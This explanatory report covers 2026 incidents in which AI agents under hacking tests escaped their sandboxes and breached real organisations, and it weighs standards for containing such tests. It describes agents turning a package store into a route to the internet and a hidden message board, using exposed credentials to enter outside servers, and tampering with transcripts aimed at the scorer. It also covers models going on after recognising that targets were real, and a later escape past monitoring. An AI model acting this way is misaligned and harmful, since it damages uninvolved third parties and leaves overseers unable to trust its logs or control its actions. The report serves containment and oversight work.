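# Standards and regulation for securing the environments in which AI agents are tested

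## What a test environment for AI agents is and what securing it requires

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a network connection. Software around the model runs each command the model writes and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command, sometimes for hours. A chatbot, by contrast, only returns text and leaves any action to the person who reads it. Developers test agents before release, and some of the tests measure how well an agent can break into computers. They run these tests in an evaluation environment, a set of machines, networks, accounts and software that should let the agent work while keeping it away from real systems. In 2026 several such environments failed, and agents under test entered the systems of companies and public bodies that had no part in the tests. It was unclear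 whether any security standard or AI law governed how the tests ran.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers test a model to find out what it can do and to decide which safeguards the public version needs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives both reasons. It describes the July 2026 tests in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that researchers at several universities and a Max Planck Institute built the tasks from real vulnerabilities in popular software such as the Linux kernel. The agent has to turn a reported flaw into a working attack. Simpler hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent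 must find a hidden piece of information on a target machine.

The public versions of these models come with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. If a classifier blocks an attack during a test, the tester does not learn whether the model could have carried it out. OpenAI therefore runs ExploitGym without classifiers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests developers' models, also disables them "to best assess the maximum capability of models", according to its statement in ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). When testers reduce these safeguards, protecting everyone else depends on the test environment. Anthropic, whose models entered three organisations' systems during tests with an outside evaluator, said the guardrails on its public models would have blocked these actions, according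 to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

### The parts of an evaluation environment

A test environment for AI agents is built around a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should stop whatever runs inside it from reaching anything outside. The model usually runs on other machines, and only its commands run in the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Each test run had its own container, a closed compartment for one workload. OpenAI set the network rules separately from the container so that they could vary between tests.

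The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent. It supplies the tools, passes commands to the sandbox and returns the results. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, uses the word more broadly in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) to include controls, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure. Under that definition, a missing alarm is a defect in the harness, just as a faulty tool is.

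Outbound access means any network path from the environment to other systems. Many tests need some, because an agent that writes or attacks software often has to install software packages first. ExploitGym allowed connections to a short list of package stores and development tools and blocked all others. OpenAI hosted its own package server so that sandboxes would not contact the public stores directly. But the server had an internet connection to fetch packages, and in July the agents got out through it. A service that the tester permits therefore counts as outbound access, even if the test plan describes the sandbox as offline.

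Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that open an account or a service. The tester supplies some of them, and ASD advises that these be short-lived, quick for operators to revoke, and limited to the permissions the task needs. An agent with internet access can also find credentials that strangers have left exposed online, and changing the environment's settings does not remove those.

Logs record the agent's commands, its network connections and often the model's written reasoning. The protection they provide depends on when someone reads them. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs and only then identified incidents dating back as far as April.

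Different organisations may run these parts. OpenAI ran the July tests itself, using package software from another company, JFrog, and tasks from academic researchers. Anthropic, Google and Meta used Irregular, a security company in San Francisco, to test their models. The UK institute runs its own tests on models from several developers. When the work is split between a developer and an evaluator, the developer knows the model best and the evaluator knows the network best, so a wrong assumption about the other's part can go unnoticed. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how tests with internet access should run.

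### The incidents disclosed in 2026

OpenAI disclosed its breach of Hugging Face on 21 July, and Anthropic made its own disclosure at the end of the month. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in its tests had acted against real people and organisations. Meta said on 5 August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access during a test and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. According to a press report cited in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and it altered the victim's internal environment. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test that Irregular ran, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials from a public repository, and that it had stopped when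 it recognised that the companies were real. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI published six more incidents on 16 September, including models that concealed mistakes and models that uploaded files to public websites. Later that month OpenAI disclosed unexpected activity on US government websites, as Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reports, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) dates a further case to 2 October, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts another four by 16 October, two of which OpenAI rated "critical".

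Irregular confirmed that the same security issues lay behind the Gemini case and the similar cases at other developers, so the incidents at three companies all trace back to one evaluator's set-up. The list is also incomplete. OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties by late September and was still conducting its review, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

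The causes also differ, and so do the remedies. At Meta, Anthropic and Google, a network connection was open because of errors in setting up the tests. In July, OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The UK institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. Checking the connection before the tests began would have caught the set-up errors but would not have helped the UK institute. Some of the OpenAI cases also arose during model training, so a rule that covers only evaluations would miss them.

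### Keeping an agent in

Ordinary computer security is designed to protect valuable systems and data from outside attackers. In a test environment, the agent is already inside, with a command line and working accounts, and its assigned task may be to find and exploit software flaws. Protecting outside systems from such an agent is called containment, and the usual defences do not automatically provide it. For example, a firewall that blocks every incoming connection may still allow outgoing ones without restriction.

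The other difference is who bears the loss. A company that fails to protect its own data suffers at least some of the damage, which gives it a reason to spend money on prevention. When an agent escapes a test environment, much of the damage falls on people who never agreed to the test. In the July events, the agents broke into OpenAI's research systems, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customer data or products. The agents also got into Hugging Face's production servers. Outsiders may not know that they have been affected. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations its models had entered, and neither had detected the activity.

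They then depend on the developer to tell them. OpenAI discovered the June breaches in Australia in August and informed the authorities in September, through a general email address (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). One of the breached systems was a Medicare data portal, and officials learned of that breach almost three months after it happened (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet judged both the timing and the method of the disclosure inadequate. The department also noted that market incentives push developers to build more capable systems quickly, and argued that regulation should create equally strong incentives for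 safety.

Security specialists disagree about how new the problem is. Fried and Sabin write that many think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. One specialist, Keirstead, asked in an interview with the technology news site The Stack why OpenAI had not made outbound traffic impossible. Keirstead said it is standard in high-security tests to place the sandbox behind a hardware data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. An agent that needed a package would ask a human operator or another agent, who would put it in a read-only location. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, conceded that the company had lacked sufficient controls, but said the models had also improved faster than it expected.

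The physical barrier Keirstead proposes suits tests that do not need the internet. Irregular said that Gemini should not have been able to get online at all, so a barrier would not have interfered with that test. It suits the UK AI Security Institute's work less well, because the institute gave agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Testers who want that realism have to rely on limiting where the agent can go and on someone who watches the run and can end it.

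### Instruments and their force

Rules on these matters can take six forms, which differ in whom they bind and what happens to those who ignore them. A statute, such as California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act, binds everyone who falls within its definitions, and an authority can penalise those who break it. A code of practice spells out how to meet a statute's general duties. Signing the EU's code for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

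A certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, contains requirements that an outside auditor can check. Companies mostly seek the certificate because customers want to see it. A control catalogue is a long list of safeguards that an organisation chooses from according to its risks. The best-known one, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is compulsory for US federal agencies and optional for most private companies.

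Cyber security agencies also publish voluntary guidance. On 1 May 2026, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued a joint guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate AI agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). ASD published its guide to test environments on 12 November, after the incidents. It addresses this problem directly, but a company that disregards it faces no penalty.

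Finally, a contract binds only the parties who sign it, here the developer and the evaluator. It can make any of the voluntary documents binding on them, for instance if a developer makes following ASD's advice a condition of the work. The companies whose systems an agent might enter are not parties to the contract, so they generally cannot enforce it.

### Eight questions for any framework

Whether a framework of any of these kinds would have governed the tests of 2026 depends on the answers to eight questions.

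1. **Does the framework apply to tests before release and inside the company?** Many product rules take effect only when a product reaches the market, and the model behind most of the July breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.
2. **Must someone check the isolation before a run?** An attempt to reach an outside address from within the sandbox takes moments and would expose a connection that nobody meant to leave open.
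3. **Does it restrict outbound access, including through permitted services?** A ban on "internet access" is of little use if a package server inside the environment can pass requests on.
4. **Must the tester state the permitted targets?** Gemini's assigned target was a fictional company that had the same name as a real one, and a list of exact network addresses would have told the two apart.
5. **Does it require live monitoring, with authority to stop a run?** OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July.
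6. **Are the controls stricter when the tester reduces the safeguards?** ASD places tests with reduced or disabled safeguards in its higher-risk group, along with tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access.
7. **Does it divide duties between the developer and an outside evaluator?** Unless a document names the party responsible for closing the network, each side can believe that the other has done it.
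8. **Must someone report failures to an authority and to those harmed?** Chen said in September that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards; OpenAI's voluntary procedure promises publication within six or twelve business days for simpler cases and sets a longer process for complex ones that involve third parties.

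## OpenAI's July 2026 tests and the breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through software flaws, but decisions by OpenAI's staff also contributed. The staff had seen signs of trouble three times before. After the third time, they shut down the affected service, repaired it and restarted the tests. Nearly everything known about those decisions comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

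### The environment as designed

OpenAI meant some runs to have no internet access or tools. Others could fetch web pages through a cache, a server that retrieved them under centrally enforced rules. OpenAI says it set these rules by weighing security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

The agents ran in separate containers, but they installed software from the same internal package store, and many logged in with the same credential. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later examined the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the store's software does not separate the activity of different users, so agents could notice other agents fetching packages. The shared credential also made it harder to trace an action in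 the store to a particular run. A rule requiring a separate credential for each run would have made the agents' activity easier to follow and cut off.

The tests also gave agents a reason to look for other ways to succeed. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, to measure the limit of the agents' ability. It found that the longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox.

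### Warning signs in May and June

The first signs came from training runs. On 8 May an agent received a task that relied on online files it could not open. It attacked the package store to get internet access and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. They did not need to exploit a software flaw, because the shared credential already allowed them to write there.

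By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. That same day, other agents working through the web cache found Hugging Face users' access keys exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July breach, but it is the earliest confirmed case of its agents writing a file to an outside platform. A duty to notify affected outsiders could have applied from that day.

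Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. Yet in July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. An escalation rule could have required the team to report any unapproved connection to one person responsible for containment, who would then check every other workload that used the same service. The rule would have had to cover training as well as evaluations, because the agents were in training when the team noticed them.

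The second occasion came a month later. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to the run and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get into other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this alert among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

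The responders already knew that the agents had used a shared service for a purpose nobody had approved. This was stronger evidence of a problem than an alert alone, since hostile-looking traffic is normal in a hacking test. A rule could have required the run to stop in that situation unless a named person with the authority to end it could explain the activity. Such a rule would interrupt some tests because of false alarms. OpenAI accepted that drawback in August, when it adopted a similar rule for its most serious alerts.

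### The restart on 7 July

Agent activity overloaded the package store, which failed late on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, and this time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes that showed the agents had taken control of the store. The responders took the store offline that day, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July OpenAI had rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known flaw and reported it to JFrog, the store's developer. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

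The repairs addressed how the agents had become administrators, but not the wider problem that a service inside the environment could still make internet requests on an agent's behalf. Rebuilding the store erased the message board only as a side effect, because the people in charge of the response did not know the board's significance. The model that drove most of the later breach had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet connection were available, and the repairs did not change what it had learned. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more frequent over one of the training runs that contributed to that model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them.

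A rule could have required someone outside the team that wanted the results to carry out a review before the tests resumed. The reviewer would have had to ask how the agents had used the store since May, which other runs had access to it, and whether the same model should go back into the environment. A quick connection check would probably not have been enough. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July, which would have suggested that it was secure, but another attempt succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July. To find the remaining route, OpenAI would have needed to let a capable attacker, human or AI, search for it before the restart.

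### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages in the package store and rebuilt their message board. On 9 July one of them gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package store, a permitted service with no second barrier behind it.

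The agents searched for material about their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the company's production servers, obtain some internal data and download four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrative control across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and stored files using someone's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name.

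OpenAI concludes from this that no single control should count as fully reliable and that each security objective needs several independent ones. A rule based on this conclusion would require a tester to assume that the agent will take over the sandbox, or a service connected to it, and to show what would still stop the agent from reaching the internet. The controls would have to be independent because two firewalls that trust the same package store are no better than one if the agent controls the store.

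### Detection and notification

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

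Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. That activity set off the alert of 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The attack on Hugging Face had not triggered any alert that led OpenAI to it. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and OpenAI's package store appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

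OpenAI told Hugging Face about the breach on the same day it understood what had happened. A notification deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach would therefore have changed little, whether or not this breach was reportable under California's SB 53. The delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened. A requirement to monitor outgoing traffic during the run, or to review the logs of every hacking test within a day or two, would have led OpenAI to discover the breach sooner.

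Stopping everything also took longer than finding the cause. Authority to stop a test is of limited use without a complete list of what is running. OpenAI began to shut down ExploitGym soon after the alert and blocked it from running at all on 20 July. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training of the main model and of models derived from it, but on 29 July it found one more version of these models still running.

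### The assessment by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident, and the two organizations published their assessment on the same day as OpenAI's report. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR states that, except where noted in the assessment, none of the removed information was important to its conclusions.

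The assessment contains no finding on how OpenAI handled the incident. OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions, all about the models and agents involved, their instructions, their reasoning and the benchmark. The effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, but almost all the records it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Either way, no outside investigator has published a judgement on the advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies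 from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting choices.

Their findings about the agents are still relevant to what a containment rule would need to cover. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board in the days up to 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack accelerated, more than 90 per cent took part, even though agents recognised in their reasoning that the activity was outside their assigned task. Written limits on permitted targets would probably not have stopped these agents, so the network would have had to enforce those limits.

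The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but expected the scorer to also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores, and a tester who looked only at the scores would have seen nothing wrong.

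METR and Redwood also found tampering in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, where the record showed a different command or result from what the agent had actually run. All the cases they saw were small trials, and the tampering was aimed at the scorer rather than at people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But METR reports altered outputs in the transcripts it received, and cannot rule out that it missed more sophisticated cases. A logging rule should therefore require a record that the agent cannot influence, such as network data collected outside the sandbox, so that investigators can check the transcript against it.

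### The changes OpenAI made in August

OpenAI announced most of its new controls in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's risk framework. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.

Under the new design, high-risk code runs in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, except through a cache for workflows that need it. Additional controls should prevent a workload from changing its network boundary. These measures address the gap that the package store had left.

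OpenAI also extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to training and evaluation. Previously, this monitoring had mainly covered the use of coding agents inside the company. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning action. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and responders may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also promised to settle who decides whether to pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

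OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after refining its techniques with knowledge of what these agents had done, so it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch unfamiliar behaviour. An early page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen in June.

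OpenAI also reran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that it uses in Codex, its coding product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by more than 99 per cent. A tester who has to disable the classifiers may therefore still be able to keep the instructions about staying in bounds. A rule for tests with reduced safeguards could require the tester to justify removing each safeguard separately.

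### A second escape and the November controls

The new arrangements partly failed within a month. On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Detection was much faster than in July, when it took days, but the means of stopping a run had not improved as much.

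OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It made the restart conditional on validating the fixes and on further adversarial testing, whereas the July tests had resumed two days after the shutdown. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped.

In October, OpenAI ended live internet access for its most advanced models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company built an offline environment for training and evaluation and had its strongest models attack its boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the results, which included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These results support testing containment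 with an agent at least as capable as the one it has to hold, and they show that a design with several layers still needs such testing after it is built.

In November the company introduced a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the models stop if the system itself fails. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. These controls would have helped in September, when staff knew about the problem and the shutdown failed, and in late July, when OpenAI was still searching for running copies. But the 35 seconds start only after a decision to intervene, so a faster switch would have made no difference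 on 27 June, when staff decided that the run could go on.

OpenAI's answer to that kind of error is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power. By November it had introduced them and also required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If OpenAI had also required a safety case before restarting a test after an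 incident, someone would have had to write down on 7 July why the repaired store was safe and cite evidence. For now these are OpenAI's own rules, which it can change, though its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for stronger standards across the industry.

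## Anthropic's tests with an outside evaluator and the practices it now requires

Anthropic's models left their test environment through connections that had been open all along, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of theirs. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the evaluator that had built the environment, knew about these connections.

### A closed test on an open network

Irregular simulates attacks on made-up companies to find out whether a model could run a hacking campaign by itself. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (August 2026), it runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, on the new model and at least one other for comparison, and usually delivers results within 48 to 72 hours. That pace leaves little time to recheck an environment between tests.

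Anthropic's prompts stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but machines in it were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company's account explains what each had assumed about the network. Irregular has since promised a clearer process for documenting and agreeing the set-up of each test, which suggests that the two companies had not written it down clearly enough before.

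Some hacking tests do allow internet access, which helps explain the misunderstanding. Irregular and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) both give realism as a reason for allowing it. An evaluator that offers both open and closed tests has to know which kind the customer expects, and the customer has to write its prompts to match.

### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, over seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models ran with reduced safeguards but still had their safety training.

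Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the hidden information on its assigned target. In four runs it then attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Irregular had checked the fictional name during its initial review but missed the real company's web domain.

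Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One of the scanners exposed its owner's credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

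The environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also entered a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information.

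### The search through past tests

Anthropic began to review its past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had found three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents.

To save time, Anthropic had an AI agent do the first search, which covered 141,006 runs. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access that included the January case. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator that was to investigate the incidents.

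Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents, which is some evidence that it works, and it found no others of similar or worse severity. However, it relied on an AI model to judge the transcripts, and Anthropic's wording does not rule out milder cases.

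Only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to the three intrusions disclosed in July. Irregular puts the rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says the trouble usually began after hundreds of turns. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had ended. A random sample of 1 per cent of the runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. A rule that let testers review only a sample would therefore have achieved little here.

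Irregular says ordinary monitoring tools struggle with these logs because hacking tests are full of hostile activity. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec, who replied that Irregular should have solved this before it sold testing services. Part of the problem is simpler than Irregular suggests. A closed environment should produce no connections to public addresses, so a tester can raise an alarm on any such connection without judging whether the agent's commands look suspicious.

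### Operational failure or misaligned models

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic reasoned that the models arguably had good reason to take the real systems for part of the exercise, because it had told them they had no internet access.

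Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, revises that view. The company conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now also finds biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it continues its task even when this could cause harm.

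The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the original run on its own, without the context, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, only 1 per cent of the model's actions had clearly led it to that conclusion. Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the recorded run and altered the evidence it saw. In replays that began just before the model committed to uploading the package, stronger signs of a real network raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. The model abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

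The simulation explanation does not fit Opus 4.7, which wrote in its reasoning that the company was real. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic paused the replays and asked who had given permission, the model admitted every time that nobody had. The research model did stop by itself, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point, so it may have stopped by chance.

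Some of this evidence is weak. Many replays began after a run had already gone wrong, and AI models graded most of the answers. Anthropic also tried to read the models' internal states, but calls the results inconclusive on their own. It acknowledges that the false statement in the prompt contributed too. Even so, the experiments on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 are hard to reconcile with a purely operational explanation. That explanation fits better with the early Opus 4.6, which tried repeatedly to quit.

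Irregular's position is closer to Anthropic's first one. It argues that the attack on the company with the similar name shows nothing notable about any model, because the site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. Although the site's weak security explains why the attack succeeded, it doesn't explain why the models went ahead with it.

Anthropic traces part of the problem to its own training decisions. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other version, which staff found much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake, which rules about networks would not have prevented.

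A standard for test infrastructure could still have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and its findings about the models do not contradict this. But such a standard protects only while the environment stays isolated. OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a UK government test that deliberately allowed internet access. Once an agent is online, the harm depends largely on how the model behaves and how quickly someone stops it.

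Testers cannot count on predicting that behaviour, because Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. In a later simulation of a faulty hacking test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. These figures probably overstate the risk, since the simulation was designed to provoke such actions and the models were right that nothing in it was real. But they are still good reason to base standards on the assumption that an agent may misuse any opening it finds, whichever explanation of the 2026 incidents is correct.

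### The practices of 31 August

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. After the incidents, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and resumed the tests with those practices in place. The table applies the eight questions to these practices.

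| Question | Anthropic's practices |
|---|---|
| Do they apply before release and inside the company? | Yes, for hacking tests. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. It has separate measures for training. |
| Must someone check the isolation before a run? | Yes, before every evaluation. The model under test must also look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision. |
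| Do they restrict outbound access? | Yes. By default the environment may connect only to the interface that runs the model. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator assess whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. |
| Must the tester state the permitted targets? | Yes. Every prompt must give the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries, worded as instructions. |
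| Do they require live monitoring and a way to stop a run? | Yes. A monitor that knows the scope must alert a human and end a run that violates it. |
| Are they stricter with reduced safeguards? | Yes. Customers who use models with safeguards are exempt. |
| Do they divide duties between developer and evaluator? | Partly. The evaluator carries out the checks, but the practices do not say who confirms the result. |
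| Must someone report failures to an authority and to those harmed? | No. |

The default rule on connections would have excluded a package server like the one OpenAI's agents used to get out of their test environment, so evaluators would have to install the necessary software before the run.

The isolation check needs to cover more than the agent's own machine. Only Opus 4.7 had a direct connection from its container. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found inside the exercise, and the other two models went through other machines in the test. A quick attempt to reach an outside address from the sandbox would probably have missed those three routes. A check in which the model itself searches for a way out is more likely to find them, particularly if the model can also attack the target machines.

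The practices also require evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable in principle, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look elsewhere for a solution. This check is sensible, but it would not have helped the two models whose targets became unavailable during the run. To handle such cases, the harness would have to check that the target is still available and end the run if it is not. Giving the model a working way to give up would also help. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to abandon a broken task, the model abandoned it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

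The two companies' accounts of scope differ slightly. Irregular says that the instructions in the scenario with the name clash gave the target's internal addresses, while Anthropic says that none of its prompts limited where the model could search. Both can be true, since giving an address does not rule out other places. The new practices require an explicit boundary, phrased as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". This instruction still applies if the network is open by mistake, whereas the old wording became false and gave the models a reason to think that real systems were simulated.

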